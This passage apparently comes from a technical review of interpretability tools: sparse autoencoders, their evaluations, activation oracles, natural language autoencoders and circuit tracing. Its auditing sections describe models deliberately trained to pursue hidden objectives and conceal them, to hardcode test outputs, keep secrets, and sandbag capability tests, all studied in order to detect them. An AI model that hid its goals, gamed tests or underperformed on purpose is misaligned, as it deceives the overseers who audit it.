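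This doesn't explain the first experiment, where all features were equally common. But a large dictionary can also reconstruct activations well just because each one lies close to some direction in the dictionary. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and a dictionary has six directions, 60 degrees apart, chosen without looking at the data. Every activation is within 30 degrees of one of them, so a single latent captures at least cos² 30° = 75% of the activation's squared length, and 91% on average if activations point equally in all directions. Random directions cover a space of thousands of dimensions much more sparsely, but an SAE may use 160 latents at once to reconstruct each activation.

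The sparsity penalty can favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose the earlier features for French, (0.6, 0.8), and question, (0.8, −0.6), always occur together at strength 1, giving the activation (1.4, 0.2). The two correct latents reconstruct this perfectly with a penalty of 2λ, but a single latent pointing along their sum does so with a penalty of only 1.41λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that reconstruction can't reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions.

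### SAEs with parts fixed at random

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues asked how much an SAE's scores depend on what it learned. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and the biases learn.
- Frozen encoder: the directions that determine when a latent is active stay random. The thresholds and the decoder learn.
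- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction may move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the latent values for one word with those for another. For example, a good edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

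| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The team also had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict where the latent was active. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88, and the trained SAE scored 0.90.

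Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, because they use the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder comes close on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing, but neither does well on both. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing. With only three seeds per comparison, the remaining cases don't show that the baselines were as good as the SAEs.

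The soft-frozen SAE is also only partly random, and it can still learn a lot in training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent can carry information about a feature without reaching its direction. If r is a latent's starting direction and f is a feature perpendicular to it, the latent may move to 0.8r + 0.6f. Its cosine with the feature is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions. This learning may be why the soft-frozen SAE edits so much better than the fully frozen decoder.

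The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and its probing score of 0.692 is still surprisingly high. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores partly to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given direction, several times the typical value. If sentiment is linearly readable from the activations, a latent that overlaps slightly with the right direction will partly detect sentiment. A good SAE probing score may therefore reflect the same linear structure that a dense probe uses, even if the SAE has not found a feature for the concept.

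In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs produced similarly interpretable latents in trained language models and in models with random weights. A random network still receives real text, so its activations differ between words, and an SAE can pick up those differences. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found similar scores in many settings, but not all. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks replied that the results were valid, but that the automatic labelling procedure partly explained them.

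Both experiments therefore weaken the argument that if people can interpret a latent, it must be one of the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### Different seeds, different latents

If training reliably found a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed for the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with both cosines at least 0.7.

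Only 30% of latents were shared across random seeds for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so an auditor who trains one SAE will miss concepts that training with another seed would have revealed.

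Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Older ReLU SAEs overlapped with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even though TopK SAEs recovered artificial features best.

The instability could come from the SAE's loss, the model's own features, or both. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the shape of the loss, which has many local optima. They also mention that if some features are irreducibly non-linear, different SAEs might break them into linear pieces in different ways.

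*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) gives a less discouraging account. The team trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared, comparing only decoder directions. Latents reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but most did so either almost always or almost never. Removing the unstable latents, those that rarely reappeared, barely affected reconstruction, even when the team removed four times as many of them as stable ones to compensate for their being active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned substrings of words more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones.

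The unstable latents of different SAEs also spanned much the same region of the activation space. In the two-number example, this would be like two SAEs whose latents span the same sheet of paper but point along different axes. The region's effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's, so some of this overlap is unsurprising.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from stable latents. They pooled latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, initialized the new SAE with those most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. It was more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations about as well. Other groups have tried anchoring latents to the data or imposing an order on them. But an auditor may not want to select latents for stability alone. Unstable latents are active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, against 0.44% for stable ones), and a hidden objective might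 also show up only rarely.

Similar scores don't guarantee similar latents either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. Many benchmark scores were close to the reference with little data. But by the same strict definition of a shared latent, a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B shared only 2% of its latents with the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. They prove that the dictionaries will eventually agree if, among other conditions, training finds the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The seed experiments suggest that at least one of these conditions often fails.

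### Whether the benchmarks can tell good SAEs from bad ones

If two different dictionaries get the same score, they may be equally useful, or the benchmark may be too crude to separate them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested whether SAEBench, the standard set of benchmarks, which he had helped build, can distinguish between dictionaries reliably. He repeated each measurement on the same SAE, tracked the scores during training, and compared them with the ground truth on artificial data.

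Two benchmarks, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, did badly. Spurious Correlation Removal measures how much switching off the latents linked to a classifier's bias reduces that bias. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether switching off the latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected. With 500 latents switched off, both benchmarks gave lower scores as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, Spurious Correlation Removal at its standard setting ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both benchmarks.

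Probing benchmarks did better, especially the one based on the 113 datasets collected by Kantamneni and colleagues. Its scores barely changed across repeated runs, but it was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. On artificial data, almost every trained SAE detected individual features with more than 99% accuracy when the classifier could use 16 latents, but the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' latents and the true features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

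When a new SAE design beats an old one by a small margin in a single run, the difference may be due to chance. On several benchmarks, the best of four variants was different for each of three training seeds.

Benchmark noise also weakens some negative results. In SAEBench's original probing test with one latent, two single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029. They averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise, but the trained SAE's score still had a standard deviation of 0.026, so the near-tie may hide a real difference. The MIT finding that newer SAE designs hardly improved probing may also hide a real difference, since the best available benchmark has trouble detecting small improvements.

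Chanin's audit is much less of a problem for the comparisons between SAEs and dense probes. Those experiments compared how accurately classifiers detect a concept on labelled examples, and that accuracy matters in itself, rather than as a proxy for how well an SAE has recovered the true features. A safety team can therefore use the results to choose a monitor even if nobody knows what the true features are.

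### Shared models, SAEs and authors

The DeepMind, MIT and AxBench studies all reported disappointing results within a few months in 2025. Their results are not fully independent, because all three used Gemma 2 models and SAEs from Gemma Scope. The DeepMind and MIT studies also used the same layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, although DeepMind used its chat version. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed. A flaw in Gemma Scope could have affected all three studies.

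Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both of the first two papers and on Gemma Scope itself. People who work together may make the same choices about how to train and test a probe. The overlap doesn't suggest bias against SAEs, since they had little reason to want SAEs to fail.

The formula for the effective number of bets also applies to evidence. If three studies had errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), they would count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent studies.

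The MIT team's replication on Llama 3.1 8B partly addresses this worry. Because Gemma Scope covers only Gemma, the replication used different SAEs as well as a different model, and SAE probes still did no better than ordinary ones. The team and method were the same. As a control, DeepMind also trained new SAEs on chat data, and these still did worse than the dense probe. Korznikov and colleagues, who had no authors in common with either group, trained their own SAEs on Llama 3 8B and found the same small gaps, with a probing score of 0.766 for a trained SAE and 0.752 for its soft-frozen version.

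AxBench is by different authors but has less support of this kind. Later researchers considerably raised the SAE steering score on AxBench, and Jørgensen and Hansen got their poor result on Llama 3.1 8B with a procedure they had tuned on Gemma. The evidence that SAEs detect known concepts less well than dense probes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are bad at steering.

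## Auditing models with planted objectives

A safety team often has to audit a model without knowing what problem it may have. SAEs have mostly done poorly at detecting harmful requests and steering towards a topic, but both of those tasks start from a concept that somebody has already named. Smith and colleagues cut back their own research on SAEs but stayed hopeful about using them for audits, and they pointed to an experiment at Anthropic known as the auditing game.

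### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw, and other teams try to discover what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that did whatever it predicted reward models would score highly. A reward model is a second network that grades a language model's answers during training, and its grades contain errors that the language model can exploit.

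*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reuses this model and describes how Anthropic planted the objective. The first stage of training included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor therefore had to find the common reason for these behaviors, not just notice one of them, such as putting chocolate in strange recipes.

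Three of the four human teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that could replay it many times. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time (Anthropic, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). In one investigation, it used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

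The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the agents had failed independently, and one success had always been enough, four would already have reached

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%.

So either the agents made many of the same mistakes or the pooling step lost some correct answers. Anthropic also developed the agents on the game it used to test them, which may have inflated both rates.

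### How much the SAE added to a search of the training data

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning the auditing game. The two turned out to overlap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one trained without the Oxford documents. They worry that the successful SAE was in effect a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, which an auditor who has them can search directly.

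They ran the game again with a new agent and an SAE trained only on generic text. This SAE did not reliably help the agent, whether or not the agent had access to the model's training data. It had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have known biases.

A developer auditing its own model could address this dependence by training an SAE on all of the model's data. But the dependence still weakens the hope that SAEs will reveal problems nobody thought of, because an SAE may not learn a latent for a rare concept. The game shows that SAEs can contribute to a successful audit, but it is weak evidence that they found something a text search would have missed.

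### AuditBench

Testing on one model with one flaw shows little about auditing tools in general. AuditBench has 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others show up rarely. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

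Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. According to their summary of the work, before any training to conceal it, the models trained on documents admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The team therefore trained the models not to admit it. A milder method used only examples of discreet answers, and a stronger one also penalised revealing answers. The stronger method cut the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods for 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

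The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and change the instructions that precede a conversation, and each test gave it one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. This standard is generous because an audit could succeed even if the agent didn't know which guess was correct. The team repeated each audit 16 times.

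Several tools were black-box, meaning they used only the model's text. Prefilling let the agent write the opening words of the model's answer. User sampling made the model write the user's next message, and text completion made it continue raw text outside the chat format. Each of these three tools also had a scaffolded version, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and passed the results to the agent. Petri, an automated auditor, supplied transcripts of its earlier conversations with the model.

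The white-box tools read or changed activations. They included SAEs, two kinds of steering vector, and activation oracles, which describe activations in words. Another, the logit lens, decodes a middle layer's activation into words as though it came from the last layer.

| Tool given to the agent | Uses activations? | Result (over all models unless stated) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 35.5% of audits succeeded |
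| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Petri's records | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Steering towards admissions | Yes | Better than chat on 8 of 14 behaviours, for models trained on documents with the milder concealment |
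| Activation oracle | Yes | Better than chat on 8 of 14 behaviours, for models trained on documents with the milder concealment |
| SAE | Yes | Little benefit on any type of model |

The results differed greatly between types of model. On models that were trained on documents and had the milder concealment, the white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger concealment, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The scaffolded tools also helped most on models trained on documents.

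### A discovery made with an SAE

One of the models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific legislation. For the version trained on documents with the milder concealment, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 with the SAE.

The SAE tool first ran the model on 50 generic questions and recorded the activations at layer 50. For each token, it listed the 50 most active latents. Much of each list was noise, so a language model discarded the tokens whose latents had no common theme. The remaining latents for this model included some for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. The agent therefore questioned the model about AI policy until it found that the model was biased against regulation of AI specifically.

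Goodfire, an interpretability company, had released the SAE used for this discovery more than a year earlier, so the SAE can't have been trained on the planted documents. AI regulation is a common subject in ordinary text, so a general dictionary would probably have latents for it, whereas the biases of reward models are a much rarer subject.

But other tools did better on the same model. Audits succeeded 14 times out of 16 with the activation oracle, and 15 times out of 16 with both scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The team had used this model and 11 others to tune the tools, so all of these numbers may be too high.

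### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without an agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools that passed this test did little to help the agent.

One reason is that the agent often didn't use the tools. It never called text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it, so even a perfect version could have helped in at most a third of them. Scaffolding solves this by running the prompts automatically.

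Tools can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty did more damage, because the steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have and the agent followed up the false leads. The vector apparently made the models more likely to admit to things whether or not they were true. A steering vector can have this side effect even if the model represents honesty linearly.

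The third difficulty is getting from evidence to a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE found a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the answer. But the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

The weak results for SAEs therefore partly reflect the small model's limited skill as an auditor. A person or a stronger agent might learn more from the same latents. But the same agent also used the black-box tools, which didn't depend on any theory of how the audited model stores concepts.

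### Activation oracles

An SAE gives the auditor a list of latents, and she has to work out what they mean together. With an activation oracle, she can ask a question in plain English. The oracle is a language model trained to accept another model's activations as part of its input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by finetuning a copy of the model they wanted to explain.

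The question to the oracle contains placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v from the other model to the placeholder's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is the activation of the French question from before, (2, 1). Scaled to length 5, v becomes about (4.47, 2.24), so h′ is about (7.47, 6.24). An activation of (4, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle can recover how strong French is relative to question, but not how strong either is in absolute terms.

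Training used about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone they asked for.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive.
- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations.

The last kind needs no labels, so researchers can generate as much of it as they like. The whole process took 10 hours on one high-end GPU for a model with 8 billion parameters.

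Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on finetuned models that the oracles had not been trained on. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle also beat the best earlier interpretability method, which used SAEs, on a test where the model had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. It matched or exceeded black-box methods on only two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

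### What oracles assume about linearity and sparsity

Unlike a linear probe or an SAE's encoder, an oracle passes the activation through nearly all the layers of a language model. Its training doesn't require features to be sparse or linearly readable, so it could in principle decode a concept stored along a curve, or one of hundreds of features active at once. None of these experiments shows that an oracle has read something a linear method could not.

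The way researchers use an oracle can also reintroduce a dependence on linearity. To find out what finetuning changed, Karvonen and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the finetuned model's and asked the oracle to describe the difference. This works best if finetuning roughly adds a vector to the activations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found that oracles were very good at detecting a weak steering vector for talking like a pirate before it visibly affected the text. They suggest that planted behaviours may act like such a vector, which would explain why oracles do well on them.

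The main assumption is instead that an oracle, which researchers can train only on questions whose answers they know, will answer other questions just as truthfully.

### Autoencoders that use sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the need for known answers. Their natural language autoencoder has the same goal as an SAE, which is to rebuild an activation from a description of it, but the description is a few paragraphs of text. One language model, the verbaliser, turns the activation h into a text z. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

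‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R is the reconstructor.

This formula doesn't reward the text for being true or readable. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, and they penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from ordinary language. The texts explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after this initial training, and 60 to 80% after full training.

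Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version had answered an English message in Russian. The word "Russian" appeared in the explanations well before anything in the message pointed to Russia, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A probe would not have helped, because nobody would have known to train one for the user's supposed native language.

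In their rerun of the auditing game, agents with this tool found the hidden objective without access to the training data, whereas the SAE trained on the same generic text had not reliably helped. The comparison is not quite even, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained traces of the Oxford documents. The SAE had no such advantage. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, which an auditor who didn't know the answer wouldn't have known to do. At a later layer, the explanations mentioned individual habits but not the bias behind them.

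The copied weights may also be a weakness. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle trained on top of a model with a secret word very rarely recovered that word. If a model has been trained not to reveal something, its copy may inherit that behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words. This might include the trigger for a planted backdoor, which a linear method could still detect.

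### How the answers can mislead

An oracle's answer reads like an explanation even when it isn't one. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that 49.4% of answers were vague or generic. An auditor learns little from the answer that a model was "uncertain about its calculations", because this is true of most arithmetic. Specific answers could be badly wrong. While the model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that it was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

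Correct answers can also mislead. An oracle has learned to reconstruct nearby text, so it may detect nothing about the model's reasoning and only name the topic of a sentence, which an auditor could learn by reading the sentence. The oracle may also answer from its own training instead of the activations. When the researchers asked about politically censored facts, it did as well or better without activations.

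One of their experiments controlled for nearby text. They gave a model either a complete puzzle or one with a necessary fact missing, then inserted identical words at the point where they recorded the activations. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact. The activations on those words may not have contained the information, in which case no tool could have found it there.

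The researchers compared the oracle with a dense probe on the same activations in a test for sycophancy. The oracle's AUROC was about 0.55 and the probe's was 0.77, but the probe's score is probably too high because they evaluated it on its training data.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) think earlier tests underrated oracles because those oracles tended to answer "No" to everything. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 for sycophantic answers and 0.1 for others. It always says "No", so its accuracy on a balanced test is 0.50, but its AUROC is 1. On their sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.83. But the tendency to answer "No" can't explain the earlier score of 0.55, because that score was already an AUROC.

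Bauer and colleagues also trained better oracles. A language model split a record of the target model's reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. The new oracles were less vague and hallucinated less, though they still hallucinated often. Asking the same question repeatedly also helps. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. Keeping only the cases where at least 8 of 10 answers agreed raised this to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. That leaves correct answers for about 18% of all cases, so the filter removed more than half of the correct answers.

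Even with extra training on narrow detection tasks, the oracles never outperformed a simple linear probe. Like SAEs, they seem more useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for.

The explanations from natural language autoencoders have similar faults. For a passage about Korean royal records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims were also more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the input text, and auditors mostly care about claims about the model's beliefs or plans.

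An SAE is less prone to fabrication because its latents are simple functions of the activation, although its labels can be wrong and its dictionary incomplete. The two methods can therefore check each other. In one audit, researchers rigged a tool to return 492, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a graph of SAE features supported this.

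### Whether SAE auditing is a separate bet

Probing can't replace an audit, because a probe needs labelled examples of a problem the auditor hasn't found yet. SAE auditing needs sparse features and a good dictionary, which probing does not, but both methods would fail on a concept with no linear trace.

The failure of SAEs would matter much less to someone who wants audits to succeed by any means. In AuditBench, the best tools used no activations. Oracles and natural language autoencoders do use activations, but they don't require features to be sparse and linearly readable. An auditing team can switch tools, much as a monitoring team can replace a linear probe with a non-linear one. SAEs remain useful for checking what the other tools suggest, which is a smaller role than finding every hidden problem in a model.

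These substitutes also have correlated failures. On the hardest models in AuditBench, those trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Both black-box and white-box tools failed, so dense or non-linear features can't be the whole explanation. The tools all depended on the same agent. All the models had also acquired their flaws through narrow finetuning, which tends to leave easily read traces. A flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be harder for every white-box tool to find.

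Black-box tools can also detect a flaw only if it shows up in the model's output. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and auditors with only black-box access could not identify them. Auditors may still need a tool that reads activations to find flaws of that kind.

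## Tracing circuits with and without a learned feature dictionary

An auditor who finds that a deception feature is active while a model answers a question still doesn't know what activated it or whether it affected the answer. Circuit analysis is meant to answer these questions, and it depends on a learned dictionary only if the circuit's nodes are learned features.

### Circuits of attention heads

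Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes the information at each token separately. In early work on circuits in language models, researchers treated these components as nodes and looked for the important ones with activation patching, which means copying a component's activation from one run of the model into another.

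Researchers found the gift circuit this way in GPT-2 small, a model with about 120 million parameters. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", it should continue with "John". A researcher runs the model on both sentences, then runs the second one again with one head's activation copied from the first. Suppose the log-odds of "Mary" over "John" are 3 in the first run, −3 in the second, and 0 with the copied activation. The copy has then restored

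(0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 50%

of the difference, so the model probably relies on that head to choose the name.

Activation patching doesn't require features to be sparse or linear. But Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that a component as large as an attention head plays many unrelated roles on different texts, so a circuit of heads can be correct and still explain little. They also cite evidence that a circuit's measured faithfulness is highly sensitive to small changes in how researchers disable the rest of the network.

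### Replacing the MLPs with features

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic wanted smaller nodes with clearer meanings. An SAE could describe the activations before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP turned one into the other. So the researchers used a transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and approximates its output using sparse features.

In their version, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the features of layer ℓ read the activation h at that layer,

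a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ h_ℓ),

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each feature can then contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones, so the imitation of layer ℓ's output is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k.

Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty applies tanh, a function that levels off at 1, to each feature's strength, so strengthening an already strong feature barely increases the penalty.

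Letting features write to several layers shortens the circuits, because models often amplify the same concept over many layers. On a prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) represented all seven with features in layer 1.

The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on a typical token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active on a typical token and an error of 21.7%.

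Substituting the CLT for all the MLPs gives a "replacement model". For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens.

### Error terms and frozen attention

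The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so it is a poor basis for explaining the original. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the CLT's exact error back as a constant at every layer and token. If an MLP's output is (2.0, 1.0) and the CLT produces (1.8, 1.1), the error term is (0.2, −0.1). They also fix the attention patterns (how much each token attends to each earlier one) and the factors that rescale activations between layers at their values in the original model.

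By construction, this "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

Fixing all these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t},

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} adds up its effect over every direct path, including those through attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs.

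### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence or worked out "Texas" first.

Their graph contained features for Texas, for saying the name of a capital and for saying "Austin". The researchers grouped features with similar roles by hand. The table gives a much smaller graph with invented numbers. The edge weights into each node are absolute values, scaled to add up to 1.

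| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Texas | 0.7 from the word "Dallas", 0.3 from an error term |
| Say a capital | 1.0 from the word "capital" |
| Say "Austin" | 0.6 from Texas, 0.4 from say a capital |
| Output "Austin" | 0.8 from say "Austin", 0.2 directly from "Dallas" |

"Dallas" influences the output along two paths. The direct path is a shortcut with strength 0.2. The path through Texas has strength 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336, which makes 0.536 in total. If A is the matrix of all the shares, the sum over paths of every length is

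A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The same calculation gives 0.32 for "capital" and 0.144 for the error term. The words in the prompt therefore account for 85.6% of the influence on the output, and the other 14.4% comes from what the CLT did not capture. Ameisen and colleagues call the prompt's share the replacement score. In an example from the research model, it was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer.

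Real graphs can have millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For a prompt that asked for an acronym, pruning left 55 nodes.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the Dallas graph on the original model. They inhibited groups of features by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for saying a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital.

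The most direct test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers inhibited the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

### How much the interventions confirm

The Sacramento result is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step and that adding and subtracting directions can change that step, which is the kind of linearity steering needs. It also shows that the memorised shortcut, which Lindsey and colleagues think exists alongside the two-step route, doesn't determine the answer alone.

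Effects on neighbouring features are weaker evidence. An edge in the graph is the product of one feature's output direction and another's input direction, so if a researcher changes the source feature and keeps attention fixed, the target feature will almost certainly change as the graph predicts. Checking whether the effects continue through further steps to the model's answer is a stronger test.

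In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting activation changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers.

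Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases, each of which captures only a small part of what the model does.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now use these tools because Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *Circuit-Tracer*, an open library for finding feature circuits. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip.

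### Weaknesses inherited from SAEs

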